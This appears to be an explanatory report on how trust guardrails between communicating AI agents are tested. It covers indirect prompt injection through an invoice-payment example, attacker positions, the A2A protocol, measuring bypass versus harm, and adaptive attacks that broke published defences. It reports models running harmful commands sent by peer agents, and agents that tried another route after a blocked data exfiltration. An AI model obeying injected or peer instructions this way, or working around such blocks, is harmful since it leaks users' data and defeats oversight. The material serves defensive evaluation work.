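# Reliability of trust guardrails between communicating AI agents under adversarial testing

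## How agents exchange messages and where trust is checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory or other software so that it can carry out tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps its state over several turns, plans, and changes its surroundings by calling tools or writing to other agents. Ordinary software around the model, called the agent program, assembles the text the model reads (its context) and executes the tool calls the model proposes. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that work on a task by sending each other messages.

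Agents send each other instructions, reports and approvals. A trust guardrail is any mechanism that controls whether, or to what extent, an agent believes, forwards or acts on such a message. Some guardrails check the text for signs of manipulation, some verify who sent it, and others limit what the receiver can do afterwards. In an adversarial test, a tester plays the attacker and counts how often harmful messages get past the guardrail. The count depends on what the tester may control and whether they may revise the attack after learning how the guardrail works.

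The research is young and covers attacks more than defences. Chu collected 116 security papers from January 2021 to April 2026. Of these, 26 concern attacks on multi-agent coordination and the surrounding ecosystem, and 18 concern defences at any level. Chu sorted the papers alone and left out most conference talks and vendor reports, so the proportions are rough.

### One task through four agents

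Suppose a company asks its multi-agent system to check a supplier's invoice and pay it if it is correct. A supervisor agent receives the request and divides the work. A researcher agent reads the invoice, the supplier's website and some old correspondence, then writes a report giving the amount due and the bank account. A reviewer agent compares the report with the purchase order and returns an approval or an objection. The supervisor then sends a payment order to an executor agent, the only one of the four with access to the payment tool. This example is invented, but the section on permission checks covers a four-agent pipeline that researchers have measured.

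Dividing the work between agents is itself a safety measure, because the executor, which can make payments, never reads the open web. The researcher reads it but cannot pay anyone. However, the executor still learns what to pay from text that other agents wrote.

A guardrail can sit at several points between the two agents. When the researcher sends its report, a filter on the sending side can block it, and the agent program can add a cryptographic signature so that any later change can be detected. When the report arrives, the receiving side can verify the signature, check that this sender is allowed to write to this receiver, and run its own filter. The agent program then places the report in the reviewer's context, where it can attach a source label stating where the message came from and how far to trust it. The receiving model processes the label as more text, and nothing guarantees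 that it will follow it.

Other guardrails use more than a single message. A monitor can compare agents, for example by having two researcher agents look up the bank account separately, or it can track each agent's record over time and give less weight to one that often disagrees with the rest. Finally, when the executor's model proposes the payment, a permission check can allow or refuse it using rules enforced outside the model, for example that the account must be on the list of approved suppliers and the amount must be below a limit.

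The permission check rejects a payment to an unlisted account whether an attacker deceived the researcher, took it over, or was not involved and the researcher misread a digit. Because the check does not assess whether the researcher's report is true, it also allows a permitted payment based on a false report, such as an inflated amount that stays under the limit. To stop such payments, the company needs one of the guardrails that judge the message.

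Chu divides the software of an agent system into seven layers and states as a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This result depends on Chu defining the layers so that their trust boundaries do not overlap. In a running system, a filter may well pick up traces of an attack that began at another layer. Placement still matters, because a guardrail can only check the data that reaches it, and the signature check in the invoice example does not receive any data from the supplier's website.

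### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the contents of a web page and a colleague's report as one run of text, and it has to infer from wording, position and markers which parts to obey. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content that an agent reads while doing a legitimate task, such as the supplier's website in the example. The attacker only needs the agent to read that content at some point, whereas direct injection requires some access to the system because the attacker addresses the agent as its user. The effect can also be delayed. Chu describes a document, retrieved by an agent in a routine web search, that corrupts the agent's long-term memory and alters its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session.

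If the researcher worked alone, a successful injection would gain the attacker little, since the researcher can only read and write. The danger lies in what happens to its report. Computer security calls this the confused deputy problem, in which a party with few privileges gets a party with many to misuse its authority. In the original case, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, a compiler (a program that translates other programs) had permission to write to a protected system directory. A user asked it to save some output and gave the name of the billing file in that directory, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, and nobody had broken into the compiler, which used its own permission to carry out the user's request.

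The executor is in the same position as the compiler. Neither the website nor the researcher can make payments, but a claim that starts on the website can reach the executor as an approved order from the supervisor. The agent version is harder to fix for two reasons. First, the compiler's input was a file name, a definite field that a stricter program could have checked against the user's own permissions, whereas an agent's input is free text that mixes information and instructions. Second, the researcher summarises what it read and the supervisor rewrites what it received, so the attacker's claim can reach the executor in the supervisor's own words.

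Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that this loss of origin cannot be undone inside the model, because once a model has processed a piece of data, no discrete tag identifies its source. Conventional software can follow a marked value from step to step, but a model blends all its inputs at every layer. An agent program can still record, from outside the model, which sources were in the context when the model wrote a message. It would then have to trust the whole message no more than the least trustworthy of those sources, which is safe but would make nearly everything the researcher writes suspect.

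### Four attacker positions

An attacker may control a web page, file or email that one of the agents will read. This attacker usually cannot see the agents' internal messages and may never learn whether the attack worked. Identity checks do not stop this attack, because the real researcher agent passes on the false bank account with a valid signature.

A compromised agent is any agent whose messages an attacker controls or steers, whether through a tampered model, stolen credentials or an earlier successful injection. Someone who starts by writing outside content can therefore gain control of an agent, which gives them more ways to attack. They can choose the wording of the agent's messages, send many of them, and watch how other agents respond. Chu warns that a single compromised agent in a company's pipeline can spread malicious intent through the trust between peers until the whole network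 is affected. The attacker may also control any filter that runs inside the compromised agent's own software, which is a reason to filter messages on arrival even when the sender claims to have filtered them.

An interceptor sits on the channel between two agents and can read, alter, replay or drop messages. Where encryption and signatures work, the interceptor can do little more than delay or drop them. These protections need a trust anchor, an authority that all parties accept to vouch for identities. A single company can supply one for its own agents, but Ko and colleagues point out that agents from different organisations often have none in common and so cannot readily verify each other's credentials. This leaves room for impersonation as well as interception.

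An agent from another organisation may prove its identity correctly and still send false messages. Its owner may have different interests. Ko and colleagues describe a financial agent and a healthcare agent that work together across two companies, each withholding or shading information to benefit its own employer. Somebody may also have compromised the agent within its own organisation's systems, which the receiving organisation cannot inspect. Each organisation keeps its own logs, and privacy rules may forbid sharing them, which leaves less evidence for comparing agents. Ko and colleagues urge a halt to large-scale deployment across organisations until solutions to these problems exist. Their position paper presents plausible scenarios and proposed metrics but no measured rates.

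| Attacker | When the message is sent | When it arrives | Source label | Comparison between agents | Before an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of outside content | Filter can read the report built on the false content | Identity check passes; filter can read the report again | Can mark the web page as external; a label on the report names the researcher | Useful if other agents consulted other sources | Permission check applies |
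| Controller of one agent | Attacker may control the filter | Identity check passes; filter applies | Names the true sender, which is the compromised agent | Aimed chiefly at this position | Permission check applies, if it runs outside the compromised agent |
| Interceptor | Signing helps; a filter reads the text before the attacker alters it | Signature check is aimed at this position | Misleading if the signature check failed | May reveal copies that disagree | Permission check applies |
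| Authenticated foreign agent | Guardrails are in the other organisation's hands | Identity check passes; filter applies | Can mark the sender as external | Weak, with a short record and separate logs | Permission check applies |

Identity checks stop only one of the four attackers because they are meant only to establish who sent a message. The permission check appears in every row because all four attackers, or at least the dangerous ones, ultimately want some action to happen. An attacker who only wants the reviewer to believe something false, and a person to read it, never has to pass that check.

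The positions also matter when interpreting test results. A filter may stop nine in ten injections placed in web pages by attackers who get one try and no feedback. That rate is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop a compromised agent that can send fifty messages and observe the replies.

### What A2A specifies and what it leaves to the receiver

Agents from different makers need a common format to exchange anything. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one agent send tasks to another. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August, and that more than 150 organisations support it.

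The protocol standardises four objects. An agent card is a public file that describes an agent's identity, skills, address and the authentication it requires. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed or rejected. A message carries text, files or structured data, and an artifact is the task's output. If the executor in the invoice example belonged to a payment company, the supervisor would fetch the executor's card, send it a message with the payment order, track the state of the resulting task, and receive a confirmation as the artifact.

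A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. As Ghumare explains, the client does not get the remote agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. This suits companies that want to keep these details private, and it lets agents built in different ways work together. It also means that a receiver cannot inspect how an answer was produced. The state "completed" records that the remote agent has declared the task finished, and a well-formed artifact can still contain a false report.

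The protocol relies on existing web practice for security. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* describes remote agents as standard enterprise applications reached over the web, to which a company can apply the identity management and monitoring it already has. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide from August 2026, says that established web mechanisms authenticate the caller and that the server must authorise each request according to its own policy. A card can carry a signature. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), this lets a client confirm that the card came from the domain it claims. The signature covers only the card, so it does not authenticate the requests that follow or verify the skills that the card advertises.

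The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires servers to list only the tasks visible to the authenticated client. Ghumare notes that when a remote agent reports progress by calling an address the client registered, the client must check that the task is one it created. The protocol also allows extensions, and AGNTCY cites the official guidance that agents should treat extension data from an external party as untrusted input. The section on source labels and identity checks covers flaws that researchers have found in the specification.

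None of this settles whether the receiving agent should believe a message. Every A2A message has a role, either "user" or "agent". In the client code that Ghumare prints, the requesting side sends its message as "user". The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines this side as an application or agent acting for a user or another system. A request from a peer agent can therefore arrive under the same role as a request from a person, and whether the receiving model can tell them apart depends on what the agent program adds.

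### When the request comes from a peer

Models may trust other agents more than they trust people. A test first published in July 2025, and later expanded to 18 models, gave each model access to a command line and sent it a harmful command by three routes. Seventeen of the 18 models ran the command when it came from the user, 15 when it came in a retrieved document, and all 18 when it came from another agent.

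The perfect score needs careful interpretation because each model faced six variants of the request on each route and counted as vulnerable if any one of them worked. Individual attempts succeeded about four times in five on the peer route and about three times in four on the direct route. The original version, with 17 models, found a far wider gap, with 14 complying when the request came from a peer, nine when it came from a document and seven when it came from a user. The enlarged test is therefore stronger evidence that these models obeyed harmful commands in general than that they trusted peers in particular. The standing instructions also differed between the routes. Those for the peer route said that other agents would call on the model to complete operations, which made compliance look like part of the job.

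The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all more than a year old by October 2026. No known study has repeated the tests on 2026 models, so the rates may be too high or too low for current models.

The peer route failed on all three models tested when the researchers replaced the command line with a tool that did a single narrow job. It succeeded again on all three when the tool offered options broad enough to run other commands.

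## How a bypass is counted

Suppose the supplier's website in the invoice example shows an attacker's bank account, and the company still pays the right one. A filter may have caught the researcher's report. The reviewer's model may have flagged the new account. Or every model may have accepted the account, and the permission check then refused the payment because the account was unlisted. The attack success rate is zero in all three cases, but if only the reviewer's model stopped the attack, the protection may disappear when the company switches to another model.

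To find out which defence worked, a tester has to record three events separately: the guardrail misses the attack, the model complies with it, and harm results. The bypass rate counts the misses and the attack success rate counts the harm. For a filter in front of the model, the events happen in that order, so that

attack success rate = bypass rate × share of missed attacks that the model complies with × share of those that end in harm.

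Suppose a filter misses 40 of 100 attacks, the model complies with 20 of those, and a permission check stops 15 of the resulting actions. Five attacks succeed, for an attack success rate of 5% (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25). Anyone who sees only the 5% may credit the filter, even though it missed 40% of the attacks. With the same filter, a fully compliant model, and no permission check, the attack success rate could be 40%.

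The multiplication assumes that a guardrail either stops a message or passes it on unchanged. It must also start from a different point for permission checks, because they never receive the attacks that the model refused. The section on those checks covers a related measure, the Judgment Bypass Rate.

### Misses and harm in a simulated household

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both misses and harm. An embodied agent controls a robot, here a simulated one that does household tasks. The study tested each guardrail on 300 unsafe instructions under each of five attacks. An episode counted as a bypass if the guardrail never intervened, and as a hazard success if the attacker's intended harm occurred in the simulator. The attacker was the user, not another agent, so the rates do not carry over to messages between agents.

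When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, planned the robot's actions without a guardrail, 47.74% of the attacks caused the intended harm. RoboGuard, a guardrail that checks the plan against safety rules and returns a rejected plan for revision, had a bypass rate of 82.05% but a hazard success rate of only 23.85%.

Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the revised plans, which can steer the robot away from harm. This explanation fits the numbers better than it fits their definition of a bypass. RoboGuard intervened in about 18 of every 100 attacks. Even if all 18 would otherwise have caused harm, the hazard success rate would have fallen only to about 30%. The rest of the drop must come from episodes counted as bypasses, so that count seems to include some in which the guardrail did change the plan.

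A guardrail can also intervene too late to prevent harm. RoboSafe checks each action just before the robot carries it out, when earlier steps of the plan may already have taken effect. Under one attack, its hazard success rate (4.35%) was higher than its bypass rate (4.01%), so harm must have occurred in at least one case where it intervened. The bypass rate therefore can't be used as an upper limit on harm.

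### Four outcomes instead of one

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, made a similar distinction for A2A. The attacker controlled an agent with valid credentials that could send tasks to the target. The attacks tested the target's readiness to install and run a program for a peer. An attack succeeded if the attacker received sensitive data from the target's system, where Han had planted decoy files. Three agent programs, each paired with five models from Chinese developers, faced three versions of the attack 20 times each, for a total of 900 runs, which Han sorted into four classes.

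| Class | What happened | What ended the attack | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | The model | 451 | 50.1% |
| B | The model started the harmful part and then stopped by itself | The model | 124 | 13.8% |
| C | The model complied, but the agent program blocked the action | The agent program | 82 | 9.1% |
| D | The attacker obtained the data | Nothing | 243 | 27.0% |

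The attack success rate is the Class D share, 27.0%. But the model started on the harmful part in 449 runs (Classes B, C and D together), so its recognition failed, at least at first, in 49.9% of all attacks.

In 124 of those 449 runs, the model stopped by itself. In the other 325, only the agent program could protect the data, and it stopped 82 attacks. That is 9.1% of all attacks but 25.2% of those that reached the agent program. The 9.1% depends heavily on the models, because if they had refused everything, the agent program would have stopped 0% of attacks, however good its rules were. The 25.2% better measures how the agent program performs when the model has failed.

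A single success rate may not show whether the model refused an attack or the agent program blocked it. Under one version of the attack, the model Kimi K2.7 Code complied in all 20 runs inside the agent program OpenClaw, but OpenClaw blocked every attempt. When the same model ran inside Claude Code, another agent program, all 20 attacks succeeded. Someone who knew only the 0% rate for OpenClaw might have assumed the model was safe and moved it to another agent program.

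The classes describe outcomes, not what the model understood. If a model notes the danger but carries on and the data leaks, the run is Class D. This rule also hides some of the agent program's successful blocks. Han found that after a block, the model often tried another route to the same result. If the agent program stopped the first attempt but missed the second, the run is still Class D, so the 25.2% measures how often the blocks held until the end of the run.

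None of these shares estimates a real-world risk. Han tuned the attacks to spread outcomes across the four classes, so that the method had different outcomes to distinguish, rather than to maximize the attacks' success rate. The attacker followed a fixed procedure whatever the target replied, whereas a real attacker could adapt. On the other hand, none of the targets limited what an authenticated peer could ask for, as a carefully configured system would. The 27.0% is also an average across agent programs that attach different source labels to incoming messages, which are compared in the section on labels.

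A second study with the same four classes shows that the attack success rate can stay about the same while other results change greatly. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) ran one version of the attack 1,200 times under varying labels. The attack success rate was 28.3% and the Class A share was 50.8%, both close to the earlier figures. But only 17 runs fell into Class B and 234 into Class C, so the agent program apparently stopped 40.8% of the attacks that reached it.

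This does not show that the agent programs had improved, because the conditions and definitions also differed. The new definitions put some technical failures inside the agent program into Class C. Han accepts that the line between B and C is noisy and analyses the two together. They make up 22.9% of runs in the first study and 20.9% in the second.

### What the scorer accepts as success

Class D counts a bypass when data reaches the attacker. Other tests rely on weaker evidence. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark for indirect prompt injection in single agents. Its scorer recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, but the user's own task often needed the same tool. An agent that ignored the injection and queried a database for its user therefore counted as compromised. When Shaw rescored 258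 recorded runs based on what the agent had done with the tool, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

The benchmark had also failed to deliver the attacker's text to the agent in 39 of its 43 attacks, yet it counted each run as a trial. The same mistake is easy to make in a multi-agent system. If the first agent drops the attacker's text while summarising a web page, testers may credit a later filter with blocking an attack that never reached it.

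A narrow definition of attack success can also hide harm. In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) gave a single agent a malicious tool and tested whether a warning label would protect it. When the task required that tool, the label sharply reduced the share of runs in which data reached the attacker. In 76.1% of runs, however, sensitive data still leaked locally, into the conversation, the reply or a file on disk, and these runs counted as safe under the attack success rate.

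*CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence against injection, uses two definitions of a successful attack. The broader one requires the agent to perform the action that the attacker planted, and the stricter one requires it to deliver the attacker's exact text. A defence can look better simply because its testers chose the stricter definition. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on comparisons between rates that do not measure the same thing.

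### False positives and completed tasks

A guardrail that blocks every message has a bypass rate of zero, but it also prevents the agents from working. Testers therefore need a second set of runs with legitimate tasks to measure the false positive rate and the share of tasks that the system completes. The household benchmark reports both measures. The table gives its results with GPT-4o as the planner and Llama Guard, a trained safety classifier, checking the robot's plans.

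| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | False positive rate | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.74% | – | 64.77% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 80.47% | 35.55% | 3.36% | 63.76% |
| Llama Guard, text only | 44.42% | 21.18% | 21.67% | 53.00% |
| Llama Guard, text and camera image | 66.11% | 34.11% | 11.71% | 57.86% |
| RoboSafe | 7.24% | 5.75% | 91.00% | 11.33% |

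RoboSafe has by far the lowest bypass rate, but it intervened almost as often on safe instructions (91.00%) as on attacks (92.76%). A guardrail that blocked 91% of all instructions at random would have a bypass rate of 9%. The text-only version of Llama Guard intervened in 55.58% of attacks and 21.67% of safe instructions. It misses far more attacks than RoboSafe but is much better at distinguishing them from safe instructions.

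The two Llama Guard rows show the usual trade-off between false positives and bypasses. With the camera image added, the guardrail was more lenient towards both legitimate requests and attacks, so the false positive rate fell by ten percentage points and the bypass rate rose by almost 22. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer model, as the planner.

In a multi-agent system, a small false positive rate adds up because one task passes through several checks. The invoice example involves four messages between agents. If a filter wrongly blocks 3% of legitimate messages and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 11.5% of legitimate invoices (1 − 0.97⁴). Most companies also receive far more legitimate invoices than fraudulent ones, so most of what the filter blocks may well be harmless.

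The false positive rate can rise sharply while the completion rate barely falls. In the tests for *Weighing the Envelope*, Han also put the warning label on a harmless tool. Use of the tool fell from 92.8% to 51.7% of runs, but task completion fell only from 98.9% to 96.7%, because the agents found another way to do the task. The drop in tool use therefore overstates how much the label disrupted the work, but the completion rate alone doesn't show that many agents had switched to the command line, which can do far more damage than a tool with one narrow function.

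Unguarded runs are also necessary, because agents fail at legitimate tasks for reasons unrelated to any guardrail. The benchmark that Shaw audited attributed such failures to the defence and even reported false rejections for a system without one. A weak model can also look safe because it can hardly carry out an attack. One small model in Shaw's tests could not produce a valid tool call in any of ten trivial tasks, and Shaw reported its security as unmeasurable. *CounterSteer* likewise rejects an attack success rate of zero if the agent gets it by refusing to act.

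### How each run gets its verdict

Somebody has to read a long log to classify a run correctly. For the 900-run study, Han placed a relay between the agent program and the model to copy every request and reply. The agent could not edit this record, and the attacker could not access it. The record contains the full text the model received, including any source label, and every action the model proposed. Actions the agent program takes without calling the model leave only indirect traces there, so the state of the system after the run also matters.

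An AI judge, Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model, then assessed each run twice, independently, and had to save the passages that supported its verdict. Han accepted the verdict when both assessments agreed. A person decided the remaining runs, including any that the judge marked as unclassifiable.

The share of runs on which two judges agree can mislead, because judges who almost always answer "blocked" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

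κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of runs on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each class. For each class, the shares of runs that the two judges put in it are multiplied together, and p_e is the sum of these products. κ is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

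Suppose two judges each label 10 of 100 runs as successful attacks and 90 as failures, and they agree on 5 successes and 85 failures. Then p_o is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82, so κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Their 90% agreement comes mostly from obvious failures. They agree on only 5 of the 15 runs that at least one judge called a success. If each judge had labelled half the runs as successes, with the same 90% agreement, κ would be 0.80.

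To choose the judge, Han compared six candidates' verdicts with human labels on 90 of the runs. The winner matched the human label on 94.4% of them in its first round and 93.3% in its second, with κ of 0.91 and 0.89. The candidates' average κ over both rounds ranged from 0.72 to 0.90. In the full study, the judge's two rounds agreed on 806 of 900 runs (89.6%), with a κ of 0.85. The other 94 went to a person, 91 because the verdicts differed and three because the judge could not decide.

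Two rounds by the same judge test its consistency. If it misreads a certain kind of run the same way both times, no person reviews the verdict. Measured against the human labels, the judge got five or six of the 90 runs wrong in each round, which gives some idea of the size of this problem. None of those errors involved a run that people had put in Class D, but the sample probably held only about two dozen Class D runs.

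The 27.0% attack success rate is therefore more reliable than the split between Class B and Class C. If 20 of the 124 Class B runs should have been in Class C, the agent program's share of the attacks that reached it would rise from 25.2% to 29.6%, but the attack success rate would stay the same. All these percentages also have sampling error, which the next section covers.

It is harder to judge whether a bypass succeeded when the grader has to decide whether a text is harmful. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) examined this problem for safeguards around two older models that were not agents. When an AI grader received an identical prompt twice, it changed its label between success and failure in 4.7% of cases. Two different graders agreed on 92.5% of one sample of responses, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.43 because nearly all the responses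 were plain refusals.

The main grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader found that the attack had worked in 167 of them. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted all 240 as failed attacks, they would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defences.

They also had one person check 80 responses that had received the same verdict from the grader five times in a row, and that person agreed with 63 of the verdicts. Han's rule, which accepts any repeated verdict, would have accepted the other 17 without review. Han's judge had an easier task for Class D, because it only had to determine whether the data reached the attacker.

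## How adaptive tests are run and how certain their results are

In Han's 900 runs, the attacker followed the same procedure whatever the target replied. This static attack shows how a system handles one known approach. An attacker who can see a message fail and write a better one may be much more successful, so testing how well a guardrail holds up requires an adaptive attack. The result then depends on how hard the attacker tried and how many separate cases the testers ran, which a percentage alone doesn't show.

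### The loop and its settings

In an adaptive test, the attacker proposes a message, observes what the guarded system does with it, scores how close the message came to the goal, and revises it, repeating these steps until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. In the invoice example, a tester playing a compromised researcher would send the reviewer a false report, read the reviewer's objection, and use it to write the next report. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same loop and shows that a person, a search program or a model that learns from its own attempts can run it.

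If the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, it can't tell which early failures came closest, so it can't improve on them. Graded scores solve this problem, but an automated attacker may learn to raise the score without reaching the goal. This happened in one of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, who checked their attacks by hand to rule out such false successes.

Four settings determine how strong the attacker is, and a test report should state all of them. One is the attacker's knowledge, which ranges from seeing only the system's output to having the model's internal parameters. The search program reached a 76% success rate against one defence on the model Llama 3.3 without being told how the defence worked, and 95% with full knowledge of it. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak or get published.

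The feedback an attacker receives also matters. When Nasr and colleagues tested filters, they gave the attacker the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. Even a compromised agent, which can read replies to its messages, rarely sees such scores.

The other two settings are the number of attempts and the amount of computing power. The search program could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, and the learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts each. Computing power is a separate setting because an attacker can use a little or a lot of it to prepare each attempt. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on it. They argue that a defence does not provide real computational security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

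These rates may not predict how often attacks succeed against a live system, which might notice hundreds of failed attempts from one sender. However, an attacker can practise elsewhere and send only the finished attack. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that 15% to 50% of the successful attacks from a large public competition also worked on other models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST), describes a similar event in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models and broke every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

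An earlier CAISI test shows how much adapting attacks to one model can matter. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks, to test an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks well. With the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on other office tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest old one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

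CAISI measured how well a prepared attack carries over to tasks that were not used to develop it. Nasr and colleagues started their search program afresh in every scenario, which measures whether an attacker who can rehearse that exact scenario will eventually succeed. For the same system and the same effort, the second method will usually give a higher attack success rate.

### Twelve defences and their first results

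Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published or commercial defences. Each protects a single model against either a user who wants harmful content or instructions hidden in data. None of the tests involved messages between agents, so the rates do not apply directly to the reviewer or the executor in the invoice example. The results are still relevant because several of the same techniques are also used as trust guardrails.

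Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences. In the table, the earlier figures for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel come from their developers, and the other earlier figures come from a static attack that Nasr and colleagues also ran. The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

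| How the defence works | Defences | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 28% and 21% for the first two | 99%, 95% and 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 0% to 28% | 71% to 94% |
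| A check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Near zero for Data Sentinel, 0% for MELON | Bypassed in every case, 89% |

The benchmarks differ between defences, so the table cannot rank them. It also needs a comparison with unguarded models. The static attack succeeded in 30% of scenarios against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 28% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting hardly helped even before the attacker adapted.

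The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a static test could not have shown whether the guardrails added protection. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the unguarded model, 47% with Spotlighting and 81% with one of the filters. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences placed in the prompt make a model no more robust, but the drop from 75% to 47% does not fit that conclusion well. However, they ran the search only once per scenario and say that its results vary a lot between runs, so part of the drop may be chance.

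Some defences also made successful attacks harder to find. Against unguarded Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first successful attack. With PIGuard, the median rose to 46, and the search failed in 29% of scenarios. However, PIGuard also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Between them, they succeeded in all 29 scenarios that the search program also attacked, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the program had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

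The share of human submissions that succeeded is much harder to interpret. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, but the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Competitors chose how often to try, and the prize rules rewarded them for shortening an attack that already worked, which probably added many easy successes.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside content, because the attack could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are therefore weak evidence about rules enforced outside the model. The models they tested are also more than a year old. But their finding that a low success rate for fixed attacks did not predict a low rate for adaptive attacks still applies.

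### Repeating an attack or changing it

An adaptive attacker gets more tries than a static one, which would help even if it sent the same message every time. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) separates the effect of extra tries from the effect of adapting. The attacker placed false content in business services, such as email and customer databases, which an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then read. No guardrail was present, and the attacker adapted to a judge's comments on the model's responses, so the test measures the value of adapting to a model rather than to a guardrail.

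Across the same 96 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 55.2% with one try, 68.8% with three tries of an identical attack, and 77.1% with three tries using a revised attack. Repeating the attack therefore added 13 successful scenarios, and revising it added another eight. These counts include attacks that a judge rated as partly successful.

Dingeto and Leeney used a paired bootstrap to see how much of the small difference, eight scenarios out of 96, could be due to chance. For each scenario, they calculated the difference between the adapted and the identical attack. They then drew 96 of these differences at random, allowing repeats, and averaged them, repeating the process 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages ran from −4 to +21 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a large benefit from adaptation or none.

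The benefit was also smaller, about four points, in a version of the test whose fixed attacks were more effective. Dingeto and Leeney had selected the set of scenarios used because Claude Haiku 4.5 had already failed in each at least once, so all three success rates are higher than a random sample would give.

Three attempts leave little room for learning, so the result does not contradict the much larger effects that Nasr and colleagues found with up to 800 attempts. But it does show why researchers who compare one static attempt with many adaptive ones cannot attribute the whole difference to adaptation.

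### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 5%, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 99% in 100. Under these assumptions, a guardrail that halves p to 2.5% still leaves a 92% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

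The formula is wrong when some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose the attack works half the time in 10% of scenarios and never in the rest. A single attempt still succeeds in 5% of cases. After ten attempts, the attack has succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, so the overall success rate is about 10%, and it stays there even after 100 attempts. The two examples have the same single-attempt success rate, but the risk from a persistent attacker differs by a factor of ten.

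If the probability of success varies between scenarios but stays fixed within each one, the true success rate after k attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average probability across scenarios. This curve flattens as p grows, so a few very vulnerable scenarios raise the rate by less than the many resistant ones lower it. An attacker who learns between attempts can exceed this limit, because the probability of success then rises as the attempts go on.

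Several tests report both a single-attempt rate and a rate after repeated attempts, so their results can be compared with the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6 without safeguards, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last two rows are less precise because their single-attempt rates are small and rounded.

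| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRedBench, identical attack | 55.2% | 3 | 91% | 68.8% |
| CAISI, five tasks | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
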